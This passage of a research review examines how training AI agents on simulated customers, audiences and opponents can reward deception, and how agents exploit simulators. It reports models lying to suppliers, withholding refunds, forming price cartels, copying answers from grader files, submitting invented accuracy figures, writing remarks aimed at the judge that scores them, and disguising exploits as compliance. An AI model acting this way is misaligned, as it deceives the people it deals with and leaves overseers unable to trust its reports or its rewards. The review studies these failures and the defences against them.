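Over many episodes the errors average out, because true statements also appear in successful sales, but this can take a very long time. If a bluff lowers the chance of eventual success from 55 to 50 percent, it would take about 800 episodes with the bluff and 800 without it for the difference to reach twice its standard error. Checking the statement against a product table would expose the bluff the first time.

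Liu and colleagues reduced this noise by subtracting the average result for the same game and role from each result, so that a player who moved first and usually won got less credit for winning. Without this correction, the model's reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters per turn to almost nothing, and its benchmark average fell from 44 to 40 percent.

Li and colleagues also adjust for the position in which the player made each decision. The advantage of a decision is

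R − b − λ × V

where R is the final result, b is the expected result for that game and seat, V is a programmed estimate of the position's value, and λ sets how much that estimate counts. Suppose b is 0, λ is 0.5 and the player loses, so R is −1. A move made in an even position (V = 0) gets −1. A later move made when the game was nearly lost (V = −0.8) gets only −0.6, because the player was already likely to lose. This makes sense on a board, where a program can judge a position. It is much harder to write a program that judges how much trust a customer has left halfway through a conversation.

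Forecasting avoids much of the problem because the forecast doesn't affect the event. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues had the model forecast each event four times and compared the forecasts with one another, so all four were subject to the same luck. An agent whose statements change what happens next would have to repeat the whole episode to get such a comparison, and over a betting season or a long relationship with a customer, the repetitions would soon diverge.

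Frequent settlement also makes it easier to trace a loss to the bets that caused it. *KellyBench* gives a reward after every matchday rather than at the end of the season, although a mistake in the prediction program can still affect every later bet. To test directly whether carrying losses forward matters, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same bets, resetting one copy's bankroll after each bet and letting the other's carry forward, and then compare how confident their wrong answers sound. None of these studies ran that experiment.

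## Simulated audiences, customers and opponents

In sales, politics and many games, unlike in forecasting a horse race, an agent succeeds by changing what others believe, so a false statement can earn the reward as easily as a true one. In the best-known experiment of this kind, training models on the choices of simulated audiences made them more persuasive and, in most tests, somewhat less truthful.

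### Competing for customers, voters and readers

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. They prompted the models to stay faithful to the product description, biography or article. A model wrote two versions of each text. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 audience members, each with a short biography, such as that of Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each audience member wrote down their thoughts and chose which product to buy, which candidate to support or which post to like.

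El and Zou compared two training methods. Rejection fine-tuning keeps the version that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning the model wrote before it, and trains the model to imitate both. Text feedback also trains the model to predict what the audience thought. It minimizes

−log P(winning version) − λ × Σᵢ log P(thoughts of audience member i)

where P is the probability the model assigns to a text, and λ, set to 1, is the weight on predicting thoughts. A choice shows only which pitch won, while the thoughts can show which claim won it.

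They applied both methods to Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then tested the models on 1,024 new items per task. Llama won about 56 percent of simulated sales against its untrained version, while Qwen won barely more than 50 percent against its own. The trained models won 52 to 55 percent of votes in the election task and 52 to 58 percent of likes in the social media task.

GPT-4o checked the texts for five kinds of problem. The last column gives the relative change after text feedback:

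| Problem | Model | Before | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% | +39.6% |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% | +14.0% |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% | +26.8% |
| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% | +26.2% |
| Elections: populism | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% | +11.9% |
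| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% | +8.5% |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% | +188.6% |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% | −28.9% |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% | +16.3% |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% | +39.8% |

The relative figures make some small changes look large. Llama's 14 percent rise in misrepresentation amounts to about three more pitches out of 1,024, which could easily be due to chance. Qwen's rise in social media disinformation, from about 17 posts to 49, is much too large to be due to chance. But Llama's disinformation on the same task fell from about 80 posts to 57, even though its posts also got more likes.

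The abstract also pairs a 6.3 percent increase in sales with a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training runs of Llama. The sales figure comes from rejection fine-tuning, which raised misrepresentation by only 5.7 percent, and the deception figure comes from text feedback.

The disinformation test checks only whether a text contains a number that isn't in its source, so it misses false statements without numbers. For example, one article reported that a bombing in Quetta had killed at least 78 people, and a model trained with text feedback wrote 80 in its post. The populism test looks for phrases such as "the system is broken", which need not be false. Human labels matched GPT-4o's on 18 of 20 examples for four of the tests and on 16 of 20 for unsafe encouragement.

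El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The models' gains in persuasiveness were mostly larger, but the mix of problems changed. On average across both models and methods, misrepresentation rose by a relative 18.0 percent and populism by 19.3 percent. Election disinformation didn't change, and unsafe encouragement fell by 5.7 percent. Persuading an audience doesn't always require more false claims, and how much dishonesty a model learns seems to depend on what its audience finds convincing.

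The gain in persuasiveness carried over to people. El and Zou showed participants 49 pairs of pitches, one from untrained Llama and one from Llama trained with text feedback, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. The trained model's pitch won 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 percent. The reported p-value of 0.00016 is too small because it was calculated as if 19 people's answers about the same pair were independent, but the win rate closely matches the simulated one.

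The participants never saw the original product descriptions, so they couldn't have marked a pitch down for a false claim. But at the rate GPT-4o found, only one or two of the 49 trained pitches would have misrepresented the product, so most of the gain must have come from better salesmanship, with a few added falsehoods as a side effect.

### Where the simulation stops

*Moloch's Bargain* and *RLHS* both trained models on simulated customers but got opposite results for honesty. The main difference is when the reward arrives. In *RLHS*, the customer rated the assistant after learning how the purchase turned out, whereas the customers in *Moloch's Bargain* never received anything they bought.

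In one example, the model wrote a sales pitch for a Garmin watch case. Before training, its pitch made no claim about the material. After rejection fine-tuning, the pitch mentioned "high-quality materials". After training with text feedback, it described soft, flexible silicone, which wasn't in the product description. Suppose the case isn't silicone, and the false claim raises the pitch's share of sales from 50 to 56 percent. A reward of 1 per sale, given when the customer chooses, would then average 0.56 with the claim and 0.50 without it, so training would favor the claim.

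If the simulation continues until the case arrives and a returned case counts as no sale, the better pitch depends on how many misled buyers return it. At a 5 percent return rate, the average reward for the promise is 0.56 × 0.95 = 0.53, still above the honest pitch's 0.50. At 20 percent, it falls to 0.45. The two pitches are equal at a return rate of about 11 percent (1 − 0.50/0.56). Running the simulation a few days longer can therefore reward accuracy instead of persuasion, but only if enough customers notice the problem and return the case.

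Both pitches in El and Zou's simulation describe the same watch case, which suits the customer equally well whichever pitch they choose. Adding the purchase score from *RLHS* therefore wouldn't favor the honest pitch. The reward would have to depend on how far the product falls short of the pitch, as returns and complaints do. The customers also had to choose one of the two pitches, so they bought even when both were dubious. Letting customers leave without buying would give the model some reason to avoid claims that sound too good to be true.

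Running a simulation for longer before rating the advice helps only if the simulation reaches the consequence that would expose bad advice. Williams and colleagues' simulated transplant patient rated the advice after feeling the short-term benefit of skipping a dose but before any harm.

The consequences of some false claims never reach the person who decides the reward. Someone who likes a post that reports 80 deaths instead of 78 may never learn the right number, and is no worse off for it. Most voters will never check a statistic in a campaign statement. El and Zou suggest that real users could penalize invented facts using outside knowledge, which is plausible for widely known claims but less so for obscure ones. For errors the audience won't notice, checking the text against its source would work better than simulating more of the future.

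### When honest talk helps a team win

An agent has more reason to tell the truth when its listeners share its goal. Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to play a simplified version of *Among Us*. Most players are crewmates, who try to finish tasks around a map without knowing which of the other players are imposters trying to kill them. The players periodically discuss what they have seen and vote to eject a suspect. Crewmates can check some statements against what they saw, which players in the party game Mafia can't do. If someone says a player called Green was in the storage room, a crewmate who was there knows whether that is true.

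Sarkar and colleagues trained two skills together. For listening, a crewmate learned to predict the imposter from the discussion. For speaking, a crewmate's reward for a message was

crewmates' total belief in the true imposter after the message − the same total before it

where each crewmate's belief is the probability they assign to the right player. With this training, the models began to accuse suspects and give evidence. They won about twice as often as models trained with standard reinforcement learning.

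The speaking reward favors messages that lead others to the truth, an incentive the shopping assistants lacked. But it can also reward false messages. A crewmate who correctly suspects Green earns more by inventing a sighting than by admitting to a hunch, if the invention convinces more people.

The reward can also encourage exaggeration. Suppose there are four suspects, and the speaker thinks there is a 70 percent chance that Green is the imposter and a 10 percent chance for each of the others. If the speaker persuades a listener to believe in Green's guilt with probability x, and the listener divides the rest equally, the listener's average belief in the true imposter is

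0.7x + 0.3 × (1 − x)/3 = 0.1 + 0.6x

This is highest when x is 1, so the speaker does best by making the listener certain. Like the absolute-difference rule for scoring confidence, the reward has this fault because it is linear in belief. Scoring the listener's belief with a Brier score would make 70 percent the best value of x.

The listeners limit this exaggeration because they are learning too. If players who sound certain are right only 70 percent of the time, a listener trained to identify the imposter will learn to give their accusations about that much weight. But El and Zou's audience, GPT-4o-mini, stayed the same throughout training, so it would fall for the same false claim every time. Customers who learned from bad purchases would be more realistic and harder to exploit.

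### When deceit pays

The game Diplomacy gives players strong reasons to cooperate and to betray each other. Seven players each control a country in Europe around the time of the First World War. They negotiate in private and reveal their moves simultaneously, and nothing forces them to keep a promise. In 2022, researchers at Meta introduced Cicero, an AI system that played 40 online games against people. It scored more than twice its human opponents' average and ranked in the top 10 percent of participants who played more than one game.

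Cicero's planner learned through reinforcement learning in games against copies of itself, while its language model learned to imitate human players' messages. The language model was therefore never directly rewarded for a convincing lie that helped Cicero win. It wrote each message to fit the moves Cicero planned at the time, and the designers tied messages to real plans partly to keep Cicero honest.

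But Cicero revised its plans as negotiations went on, and nothing required it to keep earlier promises. A 2023 survey of AI deception by Peter Park and colleagues also describes a game in which Cicero appears to have planned a betrayal. Playing as France, it agreed with Germany to move against England, then promised England protection. A message can match the speaker's plan for the current turn and still be part of a deception.

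The MACHIAVELLI benchmark (2023), by Alexander Pan and colleagues, gathered 134 choose-your-own-adventure games and labeled their scenes for deception, harm to others and the pursuit of power. Players earned points for achievements defined by the games' writers, such as gaining a position at court. An agent trained to maximize these points generally behaved less ethically than one that chose at random. The researchers could make agents behave better, but those agents usually earned fewer points. Every choice in these games had consequences, and the games' writers decided whether a lie earned points.

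In real negotiations, too, a lie usually benefits one person and harms another. *PieArena* (2026) examined 3,270 negotiations between language models. The side that told more lies per message got a larger share of the gains, by an average of 1.86 percentage points when the gap in lying rates was one standard deviation. The analysis controlled for the models and the scenario, but it didn't vary the number of lies experimentally, so something else about the negotiations could explain the difference. If the link is causal, training a model on its share of the deal would slightly reward lying.

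### A simulated year in the vending business

Recent commercial models deceive others in much longer simulations. Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI agents, tests models in *Vending-Bench 2*, where a model runs a vending machine business for a simulated year and is scored on its final account balance. The model starts with $500, finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and handles complaints. In a separate version, the Arena, several models run competing machines at the same location. Both versions test finished models, so the results show how models behave when money is the goal but not how training on Vending-Bench would affect them.

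These are average balances from the single-player version, with conduct that Andon Labs and the press reported from either version:

| Model | Balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented supplier bids, joined price cartels |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
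| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected cartels |

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) counts a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up. This excludes ordinary errors of memory. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying its supplier $1.35 per soda and asked to pay $1.00 instead. The supplier refused. Opus then told a second supplier that it currently paid $1.00, and the second supplier matched that price.

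That lie cut the price of a soda by about a quarter. If a developer trained a model on its bank balance in this simulation, the lie would raise the reward, because the simulated supplier accepted the quote without checking it. GPT-6 Astra was honest and still earned the most, but the comparison doesn't show whether lying helps, because the models also differ greatly in skill.

Claude Opus 4.8 is an example of an honest model with poor judgment. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports that it showed none of the deceptive behavior of its recent predecessors, although it still took part in price-fixing. But compared with Claude Opus 4.7, it sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers and accepted prices about twice as high. A developer who selected models by final balance would prefer Opus 4.7, the less honest model.

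Models also withheld refunds they owed to customers. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* describes a customer who bought an expired Snickers bar from Claude Opus 4.6. The model agreed to a refund, then decided not to pay it because "every dollar matters". TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. A reward based on the final balance discourages withholding refunds only if disappointed customers cost the business more than their refunds would.

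Training on consequences could also teach a model to be honest only where it expects someone to check. When Opus 4.8 turned down an unethical plan, its stated reason usually seemed to be a penalty that the simulation might impose, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 often appealed to ethics. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a later model that refused to commit insurance fraud but lied to a supplier about a competing quote. In a larger set of the company's business simulations, the later model formed price cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. Andon Labs speculates that the model decided what to refuse based on how easily others could detect the behavior rather than how much harm it did.

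### Whether reputation restores honesty

Repeated business gives an agent a reason to be honest even when a single lie would benefit it. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) argues that a record of past results would make bluffing a losing strategy for AI agents that advertise their abilities to each other. In the proposed system, checked results would update each agent's reputation, which other agents could see. An agent could also stake some of its reputation or budget on a claim and lose that stake if the claim proved false.

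Whether it does depends on how much the future counts and how often someone catches the bluff. Suppose an honest deal earns a seller 1, a deceptive one earns 1.5, and each deal counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. A seller who is always honest earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which adds up to 10. If customers catch each deception with probability d and then never return, a seller who always deceives earns on average

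1.5 / (1 − 0.9 × (1 − d))

A deceptive seller's expected long-run profit is 10.3 if customers catch 5 percent of deceptions and 5.4 if they catch 20 percent. Honesty is more profitable once customers catch more than about 5.6 percent. If each deal counts only half as much as the one before, they have to catch more than 50 percent for honesty to be more profitable. In a simulation that resets after every sale, later deals don't count, so losing a customer costs the seller nothing.

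Experiments with language models show that repetition alone isn't enough. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three leading models play six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each model wrote a private plan, announced a move to the others, and chose its actual move. In the conditions with the most deception, more than 90 percent of the broken announcements had been planned in private, so the models hadn't just changed their minds. The same model could be completely honest in one game and break nearly every announcement in another. Some models treated announcements as promises and others as empty talk. The resulting payoff gaps appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten, so the losing models evidently didn't learn enough from being misled to close them.

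*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) points to a reason. In its simulated markets, an expert knows what a customer's problem requires and the customer doesn't, as with a mechanic and a driver. Repeated dealings hardly restrained dishonest experts, because the customers, also language models, didn't punish them. The Vending-Bench Arena had a similar weakness. Sizov (2026) reports in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* that GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to charge at least $2.15 for drinks, then immediately cut its own price to $2.14. Claude Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus accused Sol of manipulation but said it wouldn't report it, and the simulated management never acted on reports.

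In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, a visible reputation changed the experts' behavior, but not always for the better. It made experts with no special objective 5.7 percentage points less likely to plan too small a repair for a big problem. Experts told to care about overall efficiency became 7.4 points less likely to do this and also overcharged less, but they sold unnecessarily large repairs about 11 points more often. One likely explanation is that customers notice when a cheap repair fails but can't tell when an expensive one was unnecessary. Customers with partial hindsight in *RLHS* had the same difficulty when an assistant hid a cheaper dishwasher from them.

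A group can also get better results without its members becoming more honest. In the shared-resource game of *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), giving agents a memory of each other's reputations raised the survival rate from 26 to 32 percent when the rules didn't permit lying, and from 40 to 47 percent when they did. Permission to lie had a larger effect than memory, raising survival by 14 or 15 percentage points. A developer who rewarded agents for the group's survival in this game could therefore encourage lying as well as the use of reputations.

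These reputation experiments all used models that had already been trained, so they don't show what a model would learn from losing customers over many rounds of training. For that training to favor honesty, the simulated customers would have to remember the seller, discover the kinds of deception that matter, and leave when they discovered them. Models told to play customers don't reliably leave in that situation, so the designers would probably have to write that behavior into the simulation or train the customers along with the seller, as Sarkar and colleagues trained their listeners.

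## How agents exploit simulators

If a simulated customer never returns a misdescribed watch case, the simulator is wrong, and training rewards any behavior that benefits from the mistake. The agent doesn't have to recognize the mistake. If one attempt in a hundred benefits from it, training makes that kind of attempt more common, and after enough rounds the agent may do little else. Earning reward in a way that defeats its purpose is called reward hacking. How to prevent it depends on which part of the simulation is wrong.

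### Where simulations go wrong

The best-known example is from 2019, when researchers at OpenAI trained teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps. The seekers learned to climb over the hiders' walls with a ramp, as a person might. They also learned to ride a box across the floor, because the simulator's faulty physics let an agent push itself along while holding the box it stood on. Some hiders removed the ramps from the playing area by exploiting the way the simulator handled contact between objects.

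Agents can exploit a game's code even when its rules are sound. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) had language models write programs to play games about shared resources, such as an orchard that bears apples only if someone cleans the river. Each program received the live game as its input and could change values it was only supposed to read. When Gallego asked Claude Opus 4.6 to look for ways to cheat, it found five, including moving the player straight onto apples and disabling rivals. These attacks multiplied the player's reward by up to 59. Gallego saw no cheating in the ordinary runs, so the experiment shows a weakness in the code rather than a tendency of the models to cheat.

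Developers can also train a world model on recorded experience and use it as the simulator. Its errors are usually largest where the records are sparse. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) illustrate this in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* with an agent that must pass through a narrow gap in a wall, where a strong wind blows. Random movements rarely reach the gap, so a world model trained on them predicts the wind there badly. They also trained policies entirely inside ordinary learned simulators for four control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart. In three of the four, the policy failed at the actual task.

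A simulated user can be too predictable or too agreeable. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that simulated users often go along with an assistant's errors, so the assistant learns to win their approval instead of completing the task.

Sometimes the simulator is accurate, but the rules it enforces have a loophole. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) trained a model on simulated regulations, including an airline's ticket conditions. The model earned one point for every dollar saved and fifty points for reaching the destination. Its plan included booking a cheaper flight to a more distant city, with a stopover at the destination, and getting off there. It specified hand luggage only, since a checked suitcase would continue to the final city.

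Finally, an agent may be able to access the system that scores it. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models data and programming tasks in a workspace that contained some of the grader's files. In one run, OpenAI's o3 was supposed to pick out certain records from a large log, but it found a file with the answers and copied them. In a typical case of tampering, a model asked to speed up a program reasoned that changing the number of iterations would improve the reported speedup without making the program much faster. The share of runs with an exploit ranged from zero for two Claude models to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

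When the scorer is a language model, an agent can influence it just by writing to it. *OdysSim* (2026) describes a model that practiced social conversations and learned to insert claims that its relationship score should be perfect. Liang and colleagues prevented a similar exploit in *RLHS* by keeping the conversation out of the outcome simulator's prompt.

The airline loophole would work just as well with a real airline, whereas riding a box would not work on a real floor. Making the simulator more realistic therefore fixes bad physics, poor world models and unrealistic users, but it would only make a model better at exploiting real rules.

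### When a simulator is exploitable

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a precise definition for cases where the simulator gets the results of actions wrong. A simulator is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

average reward of π > average reward of π′ in reality, and

average reward of π′ > average reward of π in the simulator.

Suppose an agent can do a task carefully or take a shortcut. Careful work succeeds 70 percent of the time in both the simulator and reality. The shortcut succeeds 80 percent of the time in the simulator but only 10 percent of the time in reality. If training moves the agent from always working carefully to always taking the shortcut, its success rate rises from 70 to 80 percent in the simulator but falls from 70 to 10 percent in reality.

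An ordinary accuracy check could easily miss this problem. If the shortcut appears in 1 percent of recorded attempts, the simulator's average error across all the recorded attempts is 0.7 percentage points. Training then produces a policy that always takes the shortcut, and the simulator's error on that policy is 70 points.

A simulator can also rank policies correctly despite a large error. If it put the shortcut's success rate at 60 percent, the estimate would still be 50 percentage points too high, but careful work would score better both in the simulator and in reality. With only these two actions, the simulator wouldn't rank any pair of policies in the wrong order.

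That safety disappears with a third action:

| Action | Success in reality | Success in the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Careful work | 70% | 70% |
| Asking for help | 50% | 65% |
| Shortcut | 10% | 60% |

The simulator ranks the three actions correctly, but it can still rank agents wrongly. An agent that works carefully 60 percent of the time and takes the shortcut otherwise scores 66 percent in the simulator, while one that always asks for help scores 65 percent. In reality, the first agent scores 46 percent and the second scores 50 percent.

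The paper's main theorem shows that this is normal. At any policy, one direction of change raises the simulated reward fastest, and one raises the real reward fastest. Unless these directions coincide, some small change raises the simulated reward while lowering the real one, and the policies before and after that change are an exploitable pair. If the directions coincide at every policy, the simulator ranks all policies exactly as reality does. So an imperfect simulator has no exploitable pairs only if its errors never affect the ranking, or if it is useless because it gives every policy the same score.

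The theorem covers any set of policies that contains a policy and every variant made by a sufficiently small change to its probabilities. Restricting the agent to nearly optimal policies doesn't help, because such a set still allows small changes in every direction. Restricting it to a short list of policies might help, but the paper found no general guarantee. For faulty rewards, by contrast, earlier work showed that nearly any finite list of policies has an imperfect but useful reward that never reverses their order.

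The result is less alarming than "essentially unavoidable" sounds. It shows only that the simulator ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order. The two may differ by a trivial amount, or training may never reach them. In the three-action example, the best policy is still to work carefully every time, both in the simulator and in reality. The theorem also assumes finitely many situations and actions, and a real language model can't adjust each of its probabilities independently, so the theorem applies to one only loosely. Developers would find it more useful to know how large the reversals can get.

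### The safe horizon

The paper ignores small reversals by setting a tolerance ε and counting a pair only if both the real and simulated gaps are larger than ε. In the two-action example, the gaps are 60 and 10 points, so the pair counts for any tolerance below 10 points.

Let δ be the simulator's largest error, meaning the most by which its probability for any result of any action in any situation differs from the real one. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each step, and γ is again the discount for each step of delay. The effective horizon, which is roughly how many steps ahead matter, is 1/(1 − γ). No pair of policies can exceed the tolerance as long as the effective horizon is at most

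H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

If the tolerance is 1, which is the most an agent can earn in a single step, this simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. A simulator is safe for 11 steps if its probabilities are never off by more than 1 percentage point, and for 101 steps if they are never off by more than 0.01 percentage points. An episode about ten times as long requires about a hundred times the accuracy, because the simulator has more chances to be wrong and each error can affect more reward.

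The guarantee holds within the horizon, however cleverly the agent searches. Beyond the horizon it no longer holds, but the agent won't necessarily exploit the simulator. The bound is tight, so at least some simulators with that error have a pair that exceeds the tolerance.

A simulation has to run long enough to expose the delayed harm of bad advice, but a longer simulation gives the agent more errors to exploit. With a discount of 0.9, a tolerance of 1 requires a simulator that is never off by more than about 1.2 percentage points. This is hard to check for a language model playing a customer, because δ is the largest error over every possible conversation.

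### A predictable simulated user

*LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest experiment on exploiting a simulated user. It trains agents for customer-service work such as changing a booking. The agent talks to a simulated customer and edits a database. A program rewards each change that brings the database closer to the correct final version, so flattering the customer earns no direct reward.

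The customer still matters because the agent learns from its responses. Zeng and colleagues trained two copies of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with DeepSeek-V3.2 playing the customer. They set the customer's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, to 0.1 for one copy and 1.0 for the other. At 0.1, the customer responded to similar messages in nearly the same way.

The copy trained with the predictable customer earned more reward and learned faster. But when GPT-4.1 played the customer in testing, that copy's score on retail tasks peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then dropped sharply. The copy trained with the more varied customer held steady or improved, and eventually overtook it. Neither copy declined when DeepSeek-V3.2, which had played the customer in training, also did so in the test. A developer who tested only with the training customer would therefore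 have chosen the worse agent.

Zeng and colleagues call this hacking and suggest that the agent learned phrasings that drew extra hints from the customer. They report scores but no conversations in which this happened. Overfitting, where the agent adapts to one customer's way of talking, would produce the same curves. The practical problem is the same either way, but the evidence doesn't show a behavior as specific as "hacking" implies.

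The finding also casts some doubt on the paper's main result. After training, the agent completed 79.5 percent of tasks on a standard customer-service benchmark, up from 40.7 percent, but DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in both training and testing. The varied setting should limit the problem, but a test with a different model as the customer would be more convincing.

### Rediscovering real loopholes

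Liu and colleagues' airline rules come from SocioHack, a collection of 72 simulated regulatory settings. For the 32 historical settings, the researchers took real regulations and removed the amendments that had closed loopholes in them. They planted a loophole in each of another 20, and the last 20 move those same loopholes into invented worlds, such as a magical academy.

The policy, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, saw the rules and the scoring criteria and had to propose a plan that would score well. The instructions didn't mention loopholes. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, identified the plan's actions, worked out their consequences and calculated the points earned. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, the system added a rule against it and training continued. Each setting allowed 60 plans in total.

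The trained model rediscovered 61.25 percent of the known historical loopholes. The table compares this with three methods that used the same number of plans but never changed the model's weights:

| Method | Historical | Planted | Planted, invented worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling 60 plans at once | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Prompting again after each new rule | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
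| Combining and mutating the best plans | 53.44% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% |

Most of the model's ability to find loopholes was there before training. When asked 60 times for a high-scoring plan, an untrained model found more than half of the historical loopholes. Training added 7.5 percentage points on the historical rules, but in the invented worlds the untrained model did better than the trained one. The model may have read about the historical loopholes, which were public knowledge. The results in the invented worlds make it less likely that the model was only recalling specific cases, although the loopholes there follow familiar patterns.

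A high score could also mean that the policy had learned which plans do well with Gemini. Liu and colleagues tested this by showing the policy model 441 pairs of plans, each with one that had scored points and one that hadn't, and asking which would score higher. They showed each pair in both orders, and the model was right on 53.7 percent of the 882 questions. It was right 66.0 percent of the time when the successful plan came first and 41.5 percent when that plan came second, so it tended to pick whichever plan it saw first.

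This is weaker evidence than it seems. Training can fit a model's plans to what a scorer rewards without making the model able to say what that is. If the model had understood the loopholes, it should also have predicted the scores fairly well, because the scores depend on the rules. The better evidence is that so many plans matched loopholes that real authorities later closed. A quirk in Gemini's scoring would be unlikely to produce that result. Gemini also did the matching, but it agreed with human judgments on 93 of 100 sampled pairs. However, the matching can be lenient with broad plans. The single airline plan counted as a match for nine of the ten later amendments.

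### How well the defenses work

The best-supported defense is protecting the scoring code. Thaman hid the grader's files, blocked changes to them, checked each step separately and randomized intermediate results. Exploits fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent of runs, while task success went from 83.2 to 82.8 percent, a difference within the noise. The most effective single measure, which combined stricter checking and protected paths, reduced the exploit rate by a relative 41.5 percent.

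But these were finished models, most of them now old, that had not encountered the protections before. A model in training would have thousands of attempts to find any remaining gap. All 13 models also exploited more when Thaman made the honest solution harder and left the opportunities for cheating unchanged. Claude Sonnet 4.5's exploit rate rose from 0 to 1.8 percent. That increase is too small to be conclusive on its own, but the pattern across all 13 models is clear.

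Penalizing exploits during training has had mixed results. In *OdysSim*, using a detector to penalize remarks aimed at the judge cut them from 20–25 percent to nearly zero, though that figure includes only the remarks the detector caught. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) warn in *SimHack* that such penalties can teach a model to hide its exploits. In SocioHack, multiplying the penalties for bad outcomes by as much as 20 delayed the first loophole but barely changed how many the model found. Even when a rule was added after each exploit, the model found between 12 and 65 loopholes per setting over 100 rounds in five settings.

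Deng and colleagues looked for ways to postpone reward hacking. They recorded 325 training runs in which small models solved programming problems in environments with a known loophole, and built a program that predicts when at least half of a model's attempts will exploit it. They used these predictions to choose an order for the training tasks that let training run 96.6 percent longer before that point. Models trained on easy tasks before hard ones reached it sooner. A delay is useful if the model learns enough in the meantime, but the loophole is still there.

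Varying the simulator helped in *LOGIGEN*, though the evidence is only one comparison between two temperature settings. Zeng and colleagues regard temperature as only a first step and suggest using several different models to play the customer. Testing with an unfamiliar simulated user can detect exploitation but doesn't prevent it. Such tests revealed the problem in *LOGIGEN* and in Suh and colleagues' experiment, where an assistant trained with a role-playing user looked much worse with a more realistic one.

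Variety in training is less likely to help against loopholes in rules. After training only on SocioHack's historical regulations, the best version of the model found over 15 percentage points more of the planted loopholes than models trained directly on the settings that contained them. Liu and colleagues chose that version based on its results, which inflates the figure. Even so, training on varied rules seems to have taught the model a general skill at finding loopholes.

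Dann and colleagues instead train the simulator against the policy. One learner searches for behavior whose simulated results differ most from the real ones, and another trains the simulator on what the search finds. In five control tasks, this reduced the error by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20 in the regions where mistakes matter most. In the pendulum task, the average error rose from 0.055 to 0.076, while the error in those regions fell from 0.178 to 0.081. In the four tasks where policies trained only in simulation, those trained in the improved simulators came close to the best achievable results.

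In these experiments, a standard physics simulator stood in for reality, and the method could query it a million times. To do the same for a simulated shopper, developers would have to find the conversations where the simulation is most wrong, including misleading ones, and try them on real people. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* proposes a milder version, training the simulated user to behave more like real users.

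A theorem supports shortening episodes to reduce exploits, but there is little direct evidence that this works. Thaman found few exploits in chains of one or two tasks, a moderate rise up to four, and a jump at five. However, the fifth task was the first whose result the agent couldn't check, and Thaman attributes the jump to that. Letting agents verify more of their own work might therefore reduce exploits without shortening the episode.

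### Persuading a simulator and persuading a person

Some exploits let an agent earn reward without persuading anyone. An agent that rides a box across a simulated floor misleads nobody, and a remark that its relationship score should be perfect would only puzzle a human reader. An agent that earns its reward this way has less to gain from flattery, but it isn't learning to be honest either.

Other exploits produce text that misleads people. In one of Thaman's tasks, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to build and evaluate a prediction program. It read the code that checked submissions, saw that the checker wouldn't open the program, and handed in an empty file with invented but plausible accuracy figures. A manager who read that report would believe it too. If this happened in training, the usual algorithms would reinforce everything in the successful attempt, including the false report. Similarly, as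 the rules against its exploits accumulated, SocioHack's model often wrote plans that kept the same exploit but sounded more compliant.

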